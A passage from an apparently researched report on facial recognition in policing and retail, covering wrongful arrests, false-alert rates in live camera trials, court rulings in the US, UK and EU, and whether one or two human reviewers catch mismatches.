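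West Fargo's police were more careful with the same lead. They told MPR News (2026) that they didn't have enough evidence to charge anyone over the incident in their city. In Fargo, FindLaw notes, the county prosecutor's office sought a warrant and a judge found probable cause. Neither the prosecutors nor the judge were likely to discover which photograph West Fargo had used unless the detective knew and told them.

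Officers arrested Lipps at gunpoint on 14 July 2025 while she was babysitting, and she spent nearly six months in custody. The false match doesn't explain all of that time, because she contested her extradition and had to resolve unrelated probation violations in Tennessee. Her lawyer eventually produced bank records that placed her in Tennessee at the time of the frauds. In her lawsuit, she argues that investigators could have checked her transactions before seeking the warrant (FOX 9, *Tennessee grandmother sues Fargo after being held in jail for 6 months*).

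Fargo denies that its detective relied on the match alone. In its answer to the lawsuit, the city acknowledges that the police department had no written policy on facial recognition and gave no training of its own, according to Biometric Update's *Police deny legal wrongdoing in arrest prompted by false facial recognition match*. Electric 94.9's *Fargo Police ask judge to dismiss Elizabethton resident’s $10 million suit* (2026) reported on 2 December that the city has asked a federal judge to dismiss the case.

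The Fargo Police Department has since tightened its rules. According to Prairie Public's *Fargo PD's use of facial recognition technology is now under review* (2026), a temporary directive limits searches to the criminal investigation division, requires a unit commander's approval and allows only state or federal bodies to run them. Under the department's *Facial Recognition Technology Use* (2026), a coordinator should also review searches and their outcomes every month. These changes are useful, but a state agency that searched with the same fake ID would have returned the same sort of lead.

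The Jacksonville sheriff's office made a related mistake in a third case. A sex offender copied two photographs from another man's Facebook page and sent them to an undercover officer. According to Biometric Update's *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition*, officers ran a facial recognition search on the photographs and arrested the man pictured. A reviewer who compared the faces would have correctly confirmed the match. To catch the error, police needed evidence of who had sent the photographs.

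### Alvi Choudhury and the burglary in Milton Keynes

In its guidance to forces, England's College of Policing tells officers to treat face matches only as investigative leads. Thames Valley Police nevertheless asked another force to arrest Alvi Choudhury for a burglary in Milton Keynes, more than 100 miles from his home in Southampton. His solicitor, Gould, who is pursuing a claim against the police, gives the fullest account in *How My Client Alvi Choudhury Was Wrongfully Arrested*.

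By this account, the comparison of the two faces failed first. Choudhury's picture was more than four years old, and the officers who reviewed the match seem to have noticed only that both men looked Asian. Neither his lack of convictions nor the distance prompted anyone to investigate further. Hampshire's police held him for almost ten hours. When officers then came to interview him and saw him in person, they quickly agreed that he wasn't the man in the still. If the arresting officers had the still with them, they could have made the same comparison at his door.

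Choudhury's photograph was in the police database only because of an earlier wrongful arrest. That arrest exposed him to another mistake, because every later search could return his face. New York leaves out photographs from arrests whose records a court has sealed, and a similar rule in England might have kept him off the list.

The software may have contributed too. Gould cites tests that the Home Office published in December 2025, in which the false positive rate was 5.3% for Asian men and 0% for white men. It was 5.2% for people aged 21 to 29 and 0.1% for those aged 41 to 76. If most false matches are of young Asian men, officers should be most cautious when the match is a young Asian man.

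### Fifteen known arrests

By June 2026 the ACLU had identified at least 15 people whom US police had wrongly arrested since 2019 after a false face match, according to Reason. The ACLU's July complaint gives the same number. It doesn't name Alain Vizcay Osorio, whose Kentucky lawsuit led to an important ruling in November, so the count is probably out of date.

The count of fifteen can't be turned into an error rate, because nobody knows how many arrests have followed face searches. It also leaves out people whose cases never reached a court or a reporter, and some people may never learn that police used a face search. Even when they do, their cases can take years to become public. Maryland police had Kimberlee Williams, an Oklahoma resident, arrested in June 2021, but her case became public only in April 2026.

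Detroit police made 100 searches in 2023, and one led to the wrongful arrest of Porcha Woodruff. That rate would be alarming, especially since many searches lead to no arrest, but a single case is far too little to establish it.

A 2025 Washington Post investigation found that weak corroboration was common. The Post identified 75 departments that used facial recognition, and 40 shared records of cases that had led to arrests, Biometric Update reports. Seventeen of those gave too little detail to judge. Of the other 23, 15 departments in 12 states had arrested people without any independent evidence that connected them to the crime. The Post counted departments rather than arrests, so these figures don't show what share of arrests lacked such evidence. Many of the people arrested may have been guilty, but a department that skips corroboration can't tell which ones were.

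### The police case for face searches

A face search can give detectives a name when they have no other lead. The NYPD has used the technology since 2011 to investigate robberies, burglaries, assaults and shootings. It also uses it to identify dead people and people with memory loss, where a false match is less likely to lead to a wrongful arrest. The department calls the technology valuable in solving crimes, but its policy doesn't include a count of cases solved. Such a count also wouldn't show how many of those cases the police would have solved without it.

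The Pinellas County Sheriff's Office, which runs the Florida database behind Dillon's arrest, blames the officers who misuse it. In Biometric Update's *US police facial recognition pioneer blames user error for wrongful arrest*, the office argues that its results are "never 'matches'" and require independent investigation, and that Dillon's arrest reflects "a people problem". It also says Jacksonville Beach had agreed to send officers for training before they used the system. The ACLU of Florida's *Dillon v City of Jacksonville Beach Complaint* (2026) originally named the county's sheriff as a defendant, but the amended complaint doesn't.

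The county is right that an officer decided to seek the warrant. In the known cases, fairly ordinary police work would often have cleared the suspect. Jacksonville's sheriff, T.K. Waters, told Action News Jax that if anyone offered a face match as probable cause, he would probably throw them out of his office.

People also decided how the system works. The database, which 221 agencies can use, holds about 15 million arrest photographs and 25 million driving licence photographs, so a search can return people with no criminal record. The ACLU also alleges that the training materials leave users to decide whether a result is a match, without setting a minimum image quality or explaining how to decide. Telling users that a result is only a lead hasn't been enough, so an agency that runs such a database could refuse poor images or require users to record what other evidence they found.

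### What Detroit changed

Detroit paid Williams $300,000 in a 2024 settlement. White reports in *Woman wrongly accused of carjacking loses lawsuit against Detroit police* that the city's police no longer make arrests based solely on face search results, or on photo line-ups generated from a search. The line-up restriction matters more because it stops officers from treating a witness's choice of a lookalike as corroboration.

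Searches also became much rarer. Biometric Update's *Tighter policies lead to fewer facial recognition searches for Detroit police* lists 136 searches in 2021, 100 in 2023, 28 in 2024 and nine in 2025. Only one of those nine produced a lead. The publication attributes the fall partly to the settlement and partly to Woodruff's case.

The fall in searches doesn't show that the remaining ones are more accurate, and some of the searches that police no longer make could have identified a murderer. But if the recent number of leads per search is typical, 91 fewer searches would mean about ten fewer leads a year. That estimate is uncertain because it is based on a single lead, and police may get fewer leads per search if they reserve searches for their hardest cases.

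### State laws

The ACLU counts at least 20 US jurisdictions that have banned police use of facial recognition, including Vermont, San Francisco and Boston. Others, such as Maine, Maryland, Massachusetts and Montana, restrict it. Jones sorts the state rules into those that require probable cause, those that limit use to serious or violent crimes, and those that require meaningful human review.

Limiting searches to serious crimes reduces their number but wouldn't necessarily have helped Dillon, whom police accused of trying to lure a child. Human review can remove poor matches, though it is least reliable when two people look very alike. A rule against arrests based solely on a match would have allowed his arrest, because police also had a line-up. Indiana, like Detroit, forbids arrests based only on a search and a photo line-up. A New Jersey committee has advanced a bill to limit the use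 of face matches in arrest warrants.

Jones would require police to get a warrant for the search itself. This could prevent searches in trivial cases, but the judge can't know whom the search will return, so somebody still has to check the result before an arrest.

### The Osorio ruling

In August 2024, a man tried to cash a suspicious cheque at a bank in Florence, Kentucky, using a fake Texas driving licence. The teller refused, and he left. Diario Judicial's *Que el algoritmo no te mande en cana* reports Osorio's allegation that Detective Ryan Kilmer ran a still of the man's face through facial recognition software, which linked it to an arrest photograph of Osorio and to a Facebook profile in another name. Osorio alleges that Kilmer then swore in a criminal complaint that he had found the photograph using "investigative tools" and that the two men matched, but did not disclose the face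 search.

Police arrested Osorio, a Nebraska resident, in Florida in January 2025 and sent him to Kentucky, where he got bail after about two weeks in custody. A grand jury indicted him in March. Prosecutors dropped the case in May, after he showed that he was at work in Nebraska when the man presented the cheque. Every official who relied on the complaint had the same incomplete account, so the judge who issued the warrant couldn't have known how little evidence linked Osorio to the bank.

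Osorio sued Kilmer for false arrest and malicious prosecution. On 6 November 2026, Judge S. Chad Meredith, of the federal court for eastern Kentucky, let the case continue. He held that the Fourth Amendment forbids an arrest based only on "an uncorroborated conclusion by AI" (quoted in ID Tech, *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed*, 2026). He compared trusting facial recognition without question to trusting a Magic 8 Ball, a toy that gives random answers, but accepted that the software is probably more reliable.

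Kilmer argued that no earlier case had clearly prohibited what he did. Meredith answered that existing cases already barred officers from basing probable cause on unreliable evidence and from misleading a judge, and that any reasonable officer would have known this conduct was unlawful. Meredith therefore refused, for now, to give Kilmer qualified immunity. Kilmer also cited a case in which an officer relied on an FBI record without checking it. Meredith replied that failing to check the FBI's work was different from doing nothing to corroborate an AI result.

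The ruling came at an early stage, when the judge had to assume that Osorio's allegations were true. Kilmer denies wrongdoing and could still receive immunity if the evidence contradicts the allegations. No jury has decided the case, and other federal judges don't have to follow the ruling.

It also does little to address the problem with line-ups. In August 2025, another federal judge dismissed Woodruff's lawsuit against the Detroit officer who had prepared her arrest warrant. Woodruff was eight months pregnant when police arrested her for a carjacking. The victim had picked her from a line-up after a face search. The judge called her arrest troubling but found that her lawyer hadn't shown a lack of probable cause, White reports. An officer who adds a line-up to the search may therefore be in a much safer legal position than Kilmer, even though the line-up may add little evidence. Detroit's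 and Indiana's rules give people protection that these two rulings don't.

### Face matches by immigration officers

In 2025, US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) began using facial recognition in the field, where officers can use an app to search for the face of someone in front of them. *ICE's Reckless Reliance on Facial Recognition Puts Us All In Danger* (Laperruque, 2025) cites reporting by 404 Media that ICE treats these matches as definitive identifications. Police departments in Philadelphia, Los Angeles, Detroit and many other cities forbid treating matches this way.

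According to Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, ICE has indicated that an officer may ignore evidence of US citizenship, including a birth certificate, if its facial recognition app identifies the person as an alien. This is an opponent's summary of what ICE said. The written policy of ICE's parent department, Homeland Security, forbids using facial recognition as definitive identification for detentions and similar actions. Laperruque, who works for a digital rights group, concludes that either officers are breaking the policy or the department has secretly replaced it.

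An officer in the street can check a match more easily than a detective with a blurred still, because the person is there to answer questions and may be carrying documents. A birth certificate isn't conclusive, since it has no photograph and could belong to someone else, but the officer can use it to look up another record in a few minutes. If the facial recognition app has confused two people, that record may be the only sign of the error.

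## Cameras that look for listed people in streets and shops

Live face recognition compares the faces of people passing a camera with a watchlist, a set of photographs of people whom the police or a shop want to find. The software sends an alert if a passer-by's face scores above a set threshold for similarity to one of these photographs. *Police use of facial recognition* (2025), a British government guide, explains that nearby officers receive the camera's picture and the watchlist photograph and decide whether they match. They have little time to do so, because a person walking at a normal pace covers about 14 metres in ten seconds.

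When detectives search for an unknown suspect, they have a picture of the offender but no name, and the software may return lookalikes even if the offender isn't in the database. Live face recognition starts with people the police already have a reason to find, such as a court warrant, and most passers-by produce no alert. A correct live match is also more useful, because an officer who recognises a man with a valid warrant can usually arrest him, while a detective who correctly matches a face from a shop's camera may still have to show that the man committed the theft. The person stopped in a live search is also there to tell the officer if the match is wrong.

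### Nine wrong alerts in Western Australia

Between 22 June and 31 October 2026, police in Western Australia tested live face recognition with cameras on or near marked police vehicles. They made 100 deployments at 43 locations. Western Australia Police Force's *Live Facial Recognition Technology* gives the results:

| Result | Number |
|---|---|
| Faces scanned | 1,380,882 |
| Alerts | 292 |
| Incorrect alerts | 9 |
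| Arrests | 122 |
| Registered sex offenders identified and spoken to | 146 |
| People identified to check on their welfare | 10 |

The force reports the nine errors as 0.00065% of faces, or one in about 153,000. This is the chance that the camera will mistake an ordinary passer-by for somebody on the list. An officer who has just received an alert needs to know how likely that alert is to be wrong. Nine of the 292 alerts were errors, which is about 3%, or one in 32.

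As in the border agency example, the share of alerts that are wrong depends heavily on how many listed people walk past. At the Perth Royal Show, the cameras scanned 223,749 faces and produced 15 alerts. If false alerts were as common per face there as in the whole trial, one or two of the 15, or about 10%, would have been wrong.

A British trial shows how much the two figures can differ. In 2026 the British Transport Police scanned more than half a million faces at London railway stations and got one alert, which was wrong. Big Brother Watch (2026), a civil liberties group, called this a "100% fail rate", which is correct as a share of alerts. But one error in more than half a million faces is a lower rate than Western Australia's, although a single error is too few to show that the system was more accurate. Fraser Sampson, a former UK surveillance camera commissioner, observes in *Can police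 facial recognition regulation bring meaningful reform to biometric surveillance?* that the number of alerts in Western Australia reflects the watchlists more than the technology. The same is probably true of the railway trial. The better criticism is that the trial reportedly cost more than £320,000 and took almost 100 hours of police time without leading to an arrest.

Neither 0.00065% nor 3% measures how well the officers checked the alerts. They may have rejected all nine wrong alerts after looking at the pictures, or they may have stopped nine innocent people. The force says that officers check every alert before they act, considering the similarity score, how alike the pictures are and conditions such as the surroundings. But it also says that officers "engaged the individual to verify the alert", so at least some checking took place after an officer had approached somebody.

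The count of nine may also be too low, because police learn that an alert was wrong only if somebody works out who the person was. Greater Manchester Police's *Live Facial Recognition Register of Deployments* (2026) separates confirmed alerts from unconfirmed ones, unlike Western Australia's published totals. On 12 December 2025, for example, cameras in central Manchester produced 15 alerts. Police recorded 13 as true and confirmed, and two as true but unconfirmed, presumably because no officer established who those two people were.

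The totals also leave out listed people whom the cameras missed. Western Australia Police Force's *Privacy Impact Assessment* (2025) named an algorithm from NEC that London's Metropolitan Police (the Met) also uses. The Met's system recognised 89% of the people on a watchlist in a British test. At that rate, Western Australia's 283 correct alerts would mean that the cameras missed about 35 other listed people.

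### Should officers look harder or ask sooner?

Officers could spare more innocent people by rejecting every doubtful match, but they would also miss many wanted people. The untrained volunteers who judged false matches from four commercial algorithms accepted 21% of the closest lookalikes and rejected a third of the most difficult true pairs. At those rates, officers would have rejected about seven of Western Australia's nine wrong alerts and about 93 of its 283 correct ones. Real alerts probably include many easier pairs, and trained officers may do better, but some trade-off seems unavoidable.

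A short conversation can settle many of these doubts. The officer can ask for a name, look for a scar or check a police record, none of which is possible with two photographs alone. This makes it reasonable to approach someone on a match that would be far too weak for an arrest. However, the check burdens an innocent person, more so if he has to prove who he is to several officers in the street.

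Reviewers may also become less careful because wrong alerts are rare. Western Australia had about three alerts per deployment and one known error in every 11 deployments. An officer could work for weeks without seeing a mistake, like the students who saw only correct labels before the wrong ones appeared.

### How an alert becomes a stop in London

The Met has used live face recognition since 2016 and adopted its current policy in September 2024. Two High Court judges, Holgate and Farbey (2026), describe the policy in *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis*. Police may use the cameras in crime or missing-person hotspots, to protect events and important infrastructure, or where they have specific intelligence that a listed person is likely to appear. An authorising officer must decide that each deployment is proportionate. The watchlists averaged 15,537 entries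 between September 2024 and May 2025.

If a passer-by doesn't match, the system blurs the face on the operator's screen and deletes the template at once. If the system reports a match, a specially trained "engagement officer" compares the two pictures and considers whether something about the person, the system or the surroundings could have caused a false alert. Under the policy, an alert must not automatically lead to a stop, but officers are generally expected to speak to the person, subject to this check and an assessment of risk.

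Under the policy, officers shouldn't treat an alert by itself as sufficient grounds to arrest, search or detain anyone, and should make further enquiries first. An officer may act before making those enquiries if the person won't cooperate and the officer honestly believes that he has to act before he can check. He must then make the checks as soon as is reasonably practicable.

This is a sensible procedure, but the officers' quick comparison of two photographs doesn't seem to prevent most mistaken approaches. From 1 January to 10 October 2025, the Met recorded 12 false alerts. Officers had no contact with the person in four of them, so they seem to have approached the other eight. The comparison may not have prevented contact in all four, since an officer can also lose sight of someone in a crowd. Twelve cases are too few to give a reliable rate.

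The threshold has probably done more. The Met raised it from 0.60 to 0.62 on 11 July 2024, and to 0.64 two weeks later:

| Period | Threshold | False alerts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January to 10 September 2024 | 0.60, then 0.62 and 0.64 from July | 2.1% of alerts, or one per 33,435 faces |
| 11 September to 31 December 2024 | 0.64 | None of 453 alerts |
| 1 January to 10 October 2025 | 0.64 | 12 |

If 2.1% of alerts had still been false in the second period, nine or ten of the 453 would have been errors. The chance of getting none at that rate would have been less than one in 10,000, so luck doesn't explain the improvement. The new policy may have contributed by changing who was on the watchlists.

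Biometric Update's *London police win legal challenge against live facial recognition deployment* reports that the Met scanned more than three million faces in 2025 and had 12 false alerts, none of which led to an arrest. That is fewer than one false alert per 250,000 faces. Big Brother Watch's *The fight against facial recognition isn’t over* puts the number of faces at 4.2 million, which would make the rate even lower. The technology helped the Met arrest more than 2,100 people between the start of 2024 and April 2026.

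In 2023 the National Physical Laboratory tested the system on footage from real deployments. At a threshold of 0.60, it wrongly matched one in 60,000 passers-by against a watchlist of 1,000 names, and one in 6,000 against a watchlist of 10,000. This tenfold increase is consistent with NIST's formula. The Met's watchlists in 2023 and 2024 held between about 10,000 and 17,000 names, so the test implies at least one false alert per 6,000 faces at that threshold. The Met recorded far fewer in early 2024. The reason isn't clear, but some false alerts may have gone unrecognised because nobody established who the person was.

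### Eight of ten false alerts

According to the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*, the Met recorded ten false alerts between September 2024 and September 2025, eight of which involved Black people. The Met gave evidence to the High Court that the 2023 test had found no statistically significant difference in error rates by race or gender.

Ten alerts is a small number, but chance alone is not a very good explanation. Even if half the people who passed the cameras were Black, and the system treated everyone alike, there would be about a one in 20 chance that eight or more of the ten alerts would be for Black people. If 30% were Black, the chance would be about one in 600.

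The cause could be the make-up of the watchlist rather than the algorithm. If a list contains many young Black men, each young Black man who walks past has more possible lookalikes on it. To find out, the Met would need to compare the make-up of its watchlists with that of the people its cameras scan. Whatever the cause, Black Londoners who pass the cameras may be more likely to have to explain themselves to the police.

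### Shaun Thompson and his brother

On 23 February 2024, a camera near London Bridge station matched Shaun Thompson, a Black community worker who tries to keep young people away from violence, with a man wanted for breaching bail. The alert led officers to Thompson, but the wanted man was his brother, whom police suspected of seriously assaulting him.

The judgment records that the officers doubted whether Thompson was the man on the list, but still questioned him and made him prove his identity. When he refused to give his fingerprints, they threatened him with arrest. The encounter ended after they looked at information about his brother on the Police National Computer and Thompson showed them a picture of his passport on his phone. *Britain's Facial Recognition Boom Runs on Police Policy, Not Statute* (Ball, 2026) reports that the encounter lasted 30 minutes. Thompson says in Big Brother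 Watch's *Responding to today’s judgment on the Met police’s use of live facial* that he cooperated, but that his bank cards and passport didn't convince the officers.

Brothers can look very alike, so a second comparison of the photographs might not have cleared Thompson. But the officers had doubts early on, and it would have been better to check the police record available to them before asking for his fingerprints. His case shows why officers need to know what evidence should end a stop, as well as that an alert may be wrong. The Met's policy tells officers what they need before they detain someone, but the passages the judges quote set no standard for when officers should accept that the system has made a mistake.

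### What the High Court decided

Thompson and Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, sued the Met in May 2024. The Met then reviewed its policy, replaced it in September and later paid Thompson a settlement. The claimants dropped their challenge to the old policy and challenged the new one, so the judges never ruled on whether the police had treated Thompson lawfully.

The claimants accepted that the police have the power to use live face recognition. But the European Convention on Human Rights requires any interference with privacy, free expression and free assembly to be governed by law, and they argued that the policy doesn't meet that standard because it gives officers too much discretion over where to use the technology. In 2020 the Court of Appeal had ruled against South Wales Police on similar grounds, because the force's policies didn't make clear who could be on a watchlist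 or where the cameras could go.

Much of the argument concerned hotspots. The Met divides London into hexagons 400 metres across and treats those in the top quarter for crime in each local police area as hotspots. A mathematician working for the claimants first estimated that 85% of London lay in a hotspot or on an access route to one. The Met replied that the parts of hotspots where it could put cameras covered 7.6% of the city. The mathematician then counted only roads and paths, and arrived at 62%. The judges refused to admit the mathematician's reports because the area a policy covers doesn't determine whether it is arbitrary.

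On 21 April 2026 they dismissed the claim. They found that the rules on why, where and for whom police can use the cameras limit one another, and that officers must also consider each time whether the use is proportionate. The policy therefore prevents individual officers from deciding on a whim.

The judges also noted that the policy says an alert shouldn't lead automatically to a stop or an arrest, but they did not examine how well officers compare faces, which the claimants hadn't asked them to do. Inforrm, a media law website, points out that the court also didn't decide whether the Met's use of the technology is necessary, and that it heard only a faint argument about racial discrimination. The judgment favours the Met, but it provides no evidence that the officers' check works.

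Thompson said on the day of the judgment that he would appeal, and Big Brother Watch began raising money for it. There seems to have been no public decision since on whether the appeal can go ahead.

Use of the cameras has continued to grow. In a six-month pilot in Croydon, south London, the Met fixed cameras to street furniture instead of a van. More than 470,000 people passed them, and police made 173 arrests (SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026)). The Met planned to install fixed cameras on Oxford Street in December 2026, according to LBC's *Smile! You're on facial recognition*. It says it switches such cameras on only when officers are present. The judges had declined to consider permanent cameras because they thought that would mean speculating about the future.

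Staff monitor the fixed cameras remotely, while officers in the street find the person. This could give a reviewer a quieter place to compare the pictures, but each group may also assume the other has checked the match, as happened when San Francisco police stopped Denise Green. Biometric Update's *UK unveils plan for police facial recognition guardrails and oversight* reported in November that the UK government plans a specific law and a regulator with the power to pause deployments.

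### Mistakes after a correct alert

Even if the software recognises the right person, the watchlist may be out of date. The Met's policy requires officers to delete each list within 24 hours, which should prevent the use of old lists. But the court saw a schedule of deployments from April 2023 to December 2024 in which some watchlists were exactly the same size. With lists of 10,000 names or more, the judges thought coincidence didn't easily explain this, and that police might have used the same list in different places. They drew no legal conclusion. A reused list could have included people whom police had already arrested or no longer wanted.

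Officers can also misjudge what a correct match allows them to do. Half of Western Australia's alerts identified registered sex offenders, who may have been doing nothing wrong by walking down the street. The British government's guide says police stopped such people to check whether they were obeying their conditions, and arrested more than 100 for breaches. Police could question someone because of the match, but they needed the answers to establish whether there were grounds for an arrest.

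A simpler mistake is to approach the wrong person. Suppose a camera at a shop's entrance correctly recognises a banned customer in a dark coat, but a guard then stops another man in a dark coat two aisles away. The software's record would show a correct alert, and a colleague who rechecked the two photographs would confirm the match. To prevent this error, the guard has to compare the man in front of him with the picture the camera has just taken. That picture is more useful here than the watchlist picture because it shows what the customer is wearing today.

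### Rite Aid and Foodstuffs

Shops use live face recognition mainly to spot people they suspect of theft or have banned. From 2012 to 2020, the American pharmacy chain Rite Aid used it to look for alleged repeat shoplifters. Staff acting on false matches confronted customers, sometimes made them leave, and in one case searched an 11-year-old girl, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*.

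In 2023 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, barred Rite Aid from using facial recognition in its shops for five years. It found that the company hadn't put proper safeguards in place beforehand, and that false matches were more common in shops serving mainly Black and Asian communities. The Federation of American Scientists also blames poor photographs, inadequate training and the decision to use the system mostly in areas with large non-white populations.

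Rite Aid already had people between the alert and the confrontation, so requiring human involvement would have changed nothing. Poor watchlist photographs made the software less reliable and gave staff less detail to compare. Better photographs would have helped with both problems, and a shop can refuse to add a person if it has only a blurred image.

Foodstuffs North Island, a New Zealand supermarket company, set a stricter rule in its own trial, requiring two trained staff members to agree on each match. The experiment with untrained volunteers gives a rough idea of how much this could help. If each reviewer accepts 21% of close lookalikes and 67% of difficult true matches, and they judge independently, both will accept about 4% of the lookalikes and 45% of the true matches. Their agreement would multiply the odds that a match is correct by about ten, compared with about three for one reviewer.

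The benefit is likely to be smaller, even if the two people answer separately, because both can be misled by the same strong resemblance. A shop can tolerate missing more true matches than the police can, since a guard who isn't sure can watch the customer instead.

Shops have good reason to be stricter than the police before they approach anyone, because their mistakes can be harder to correct. Thompson could show that his name wasn't the one on the list. But a shop may have a picture of a suspected thief and no name, so even a passport won't prove that the customer is somebody else. The manager would have to recheck the earlier footage or find out where the customer was on the day of the theft.

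## European rules on individual review and two-person verification

Foodstuffs chose to have two people agree on every face match. From December 2027 the EU's AI Act will require the same of many organisations that use face recognition in Europe, though police and border agencies may be exempt. An older EU law requires a person to review every automated hit on an air passenger, and official figures show how many of these hits reviewers reject.

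### Checking hits on air passengers

When someone books a flight, the airline keeps a passenger name record (PNR), which includes the itinerary, contact details, means of payment and baggage. Under the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2016/681* (2016), known as the PNR Directive, airlines send these records to national offices called Passenger Information Units. Each unit's software compares the records with lists of wanted people and with profiles of how criminals tend to travel. A person must then review each match individually before the unit passes it to the police or another authority.

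These reviewers have more time than an officer watching a street camera. The records arrive 24 to 48 hours before departure, according to the European Commission (2020). If the software has confused a passenger with a wanted man of the same name, the reviewer may be able to clear the passenger using the passport details the airline collects at check-in.

A profile hit is harder to review because there is no wanted person to compare the passenger with. The signs that units look for include cash payments, last-minute bookings and routes that drug traffickers use. Suppose a woman pays cash for a ticket on such a route two days before the flight. The reviewer can confirm these facts, but they could also be true of someone flying to a funeral, so the reviewer has to decide whether they justify suspicion.

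In 2018 the software flagged 0.25% of passengers and the units forwarded 0.04%. In 2019 the software flagged 0.59% and the units forwarded 0.11%. So for every million passengers in 2019, reviewers dropped about 4,800 of the roughly 5,900 flagged, or 81%.

The EU's highest court, the CJEU, said these figures showed that at least five in six of the people flagged in 2018 and 2019 were wrongly identified. That fits 2018, but the share in 2019 was closer to four in five. More importantly, a dropped hit can be a correct match, because some countries tell their units not to forward hits for offences that the directive doesn't cover.

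The figures also don't show how often the reviewers were right. Some of the 1,100 people they referred may have been innocent, and some of the 4,800 they dropped may have been criminals. In some countries, the police told the units little about what became of the cases, so reviewers there had few chances to learn from their mistakes.

Austria's reviewers initially confirmed a much smaller share of hits. EDRi cites an official reply that covers 7.6 million records up to 14 May 2019. The software produced about 490 hits a day, or roughly 37,000 to 50,000 in total, depending on whether the count starts in March or February. Reviewers confirmed 51, or about one in 700 to one in 1,000, and airport staff intervened in 30 cases. Across the EU, units passed on nearly one hit in five that year. Austria may have defined a confirmed match more strictly, or its software may have produced far more false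 hits. Either way, its reviewers could have rejected every hit unread and reached the same answer more than 99.8% of the time, which must make it hard to stay alert for the few valid matches.

### What the court required of reviewers

In 2017 the Ligue des droits humains, a Belgian human rights association, challenged Belgium's law implementing the EU's Passenger Name Record (PNR) directive. In June 2022 the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) upheld the directive but interpreted it narrowly. The court's press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-817/19* (2022), says the system's suitability "depends essentially on the proper functioning" of the human check.

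The ruling requires countries to give reviewers clear rules and objective criteria, so that similar passengers receive similar treatment. A reviewer may forward a match only if it supports a reasonable suspicion of terrorism or serious crime, and must hold it back if there is reason to believe that the processing led to a discriminatory result. The crime must also have at least an indirect link to air travel. The European Data Protection Board's guidance, *Implementation of the PNR Directive in light of the CJEU judgment* (2025), repeats this limit. A reviewer should therefore not forward a match for a passenger wanted for shoplifting, even if the identification is certain.

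Units must document their reviews. If the reviewer and the software disagree, the police must prefer the reviewer's conclusion. The passenger must be able to understand enough about how the profiles work to decide whether to sue. If the passenger sues, the judge must be able to examine the profiles and the evidence behind the decision.

The court also barred units from using self-learning software that changes its own criteria without human review. It reasoned that people might be unable to tell why such a program had flagged a passenger, which would make the individual review pointless. This is convincing for profile hits, because a reviewer has only the reasons to check, but less so for faces, because a reviewer can compare two photographs without knowing how the software scored them.

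None of these conditions sets a minimum accuracy for reviewers or requires a second person to look at the hit.

### The two-person rule in the AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act covers human oversight of high-risk systems. Its fifth paragraph deals with remote biometric identification, which means identifying people without their active involvement by comparing their faces, voices or other bodily features with a database. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the organisation using the system may not act or make a decision based on an identification unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it.

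"No action or decision" should cover a guard who asks a customer to leave as well as a manager who bans him. "Authority" presumably means that each person can reject the match, so a junior employee who has to defer to the manager wouldn't count. "Competence" is vaguer, because the article doesn't require anyone to measure how well the two people compare faces. Australia's passport officers compared faces every day and still scored no better than untrained people.

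It is also unclear how separate the two checks must be. Recital 73, an explanatory passage reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, allows the system's operator to be one of the two people, so the operator who receives an alert could confirm it and then ask a colleague for the second confirmation. Article 14 doesn't specify whether the colleague may know the operator's answer, so it doesn't clearly require blind verification. It requires the system's maker to help users stay aware of automation bias, but in the experiments with masked faces, telling people about the algorithm's errors did little to help them reject false matches.

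The two-person rule need not apply to policing, migration, border control or asylum if it is disproportionate under EU or national law. Where no law makes this exception, the police will also need two people to verify a match. EU law already allows a single reviewer for some police searches, as under Prüm II.

The case for the exception is reasonable when officers have seconds to act on a live alert, in the limited situations where the Act allows police to use live face recognition. It is much weaker when a detective searches with a still image and has days to seek an arrest warrant. A national law could exempt only live alerts, but the Act doesn't require countries to make that distinction.

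The European Commission's *Biometrics*, a page of examples, helps to show where the rule ends:

| Use | Covered? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Searching a database for people filmed by a stadium's ceiling cameras during an incident | Yes | Visitors take no active part |
| Checking faces for banned fans at the stadium entrance | No | Visitors step up to the camera |
| Searching for a suspected burglar's face from private security footage | Yes, unless the policing exception applies | The suspect takes no active part |
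| Comparing a driver's fingerprint with the one on his own identity card | No | It verifies a claimed identity |
| Following a suspect between cameras by clothing and body outline | No | It uses no biometric features |

The stadium examples show that the two-person rule depends on how the camera collects the face, not on how a false match affects the person. A fan whom the gate wrongly identifies as a hooligan misses the game, but the rule doesn't require anyone to confirm the match before the stadium turns him away. The rule also excludes number plates, names and file hashes because they aren't biometric data. It would not have stopped Robodebt's letters or the gunpoint stops over misread plates, and it doesn't cover name matches for air passengers.

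### When the rule takes effect

The rule was due to apply from 2 August 2026. A few days earlier, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it to 2 December 2027 because technical standards and national supervisors weren't ready.

Many systems will have longer to comply. If a company puts a system on the market before the rule takes effect, the rule applies only after a significant change to the system's design. This exemption also covers later copies of the same model. A supermarket could therefore buy a face recognition system in 2029 and still not need a second reviewer, if the model was first sold in 2027. The exemption may not last in practice, since companies often replace their algorithms, but it isn't obvious which updates would count as significant. Makers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design hasn't changed significantly.

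### How much a second reviewer adds

As with Foodstuffs' reviewers, two people may each accept 21% of close lookalikes and 67% of difficult true matches. If their errors are independent, both will accept about 4% of the lookalikes and 45% of the true matches. Requiring both to accept a match would therefore lose more than half of the difficult true matches.

In practice the two reviewers' errors won't be fully independent, because some pairs are harder to judge than others. Suppose that half the false matches are easy and each reviewer accepts 2% of them, while the other half are close lookalikes, of which each reviewer accepts 40%. Each reviewer then accepts 21% of false matches on average. Both reviewers will accept 16% of the close lookalikes and almost none of the easy pairs, or about 8% of all false matches. This is nearly twice the 4.4% expected if their errors were independent. If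 true matches also vary, and each reviewer recognises 90% of the easy half and 44% of the hard half, both will recognise about 50% of all true matches.

The second person may also know the first one's answer. The last row of the table adds this problem to the previous one, by assuming that the second person simply goes along with a colleague's "yes" half the time. The final column assumes that half the matches sent for review are false. (Apart from the 21% and 67%, the inputs are invented.)

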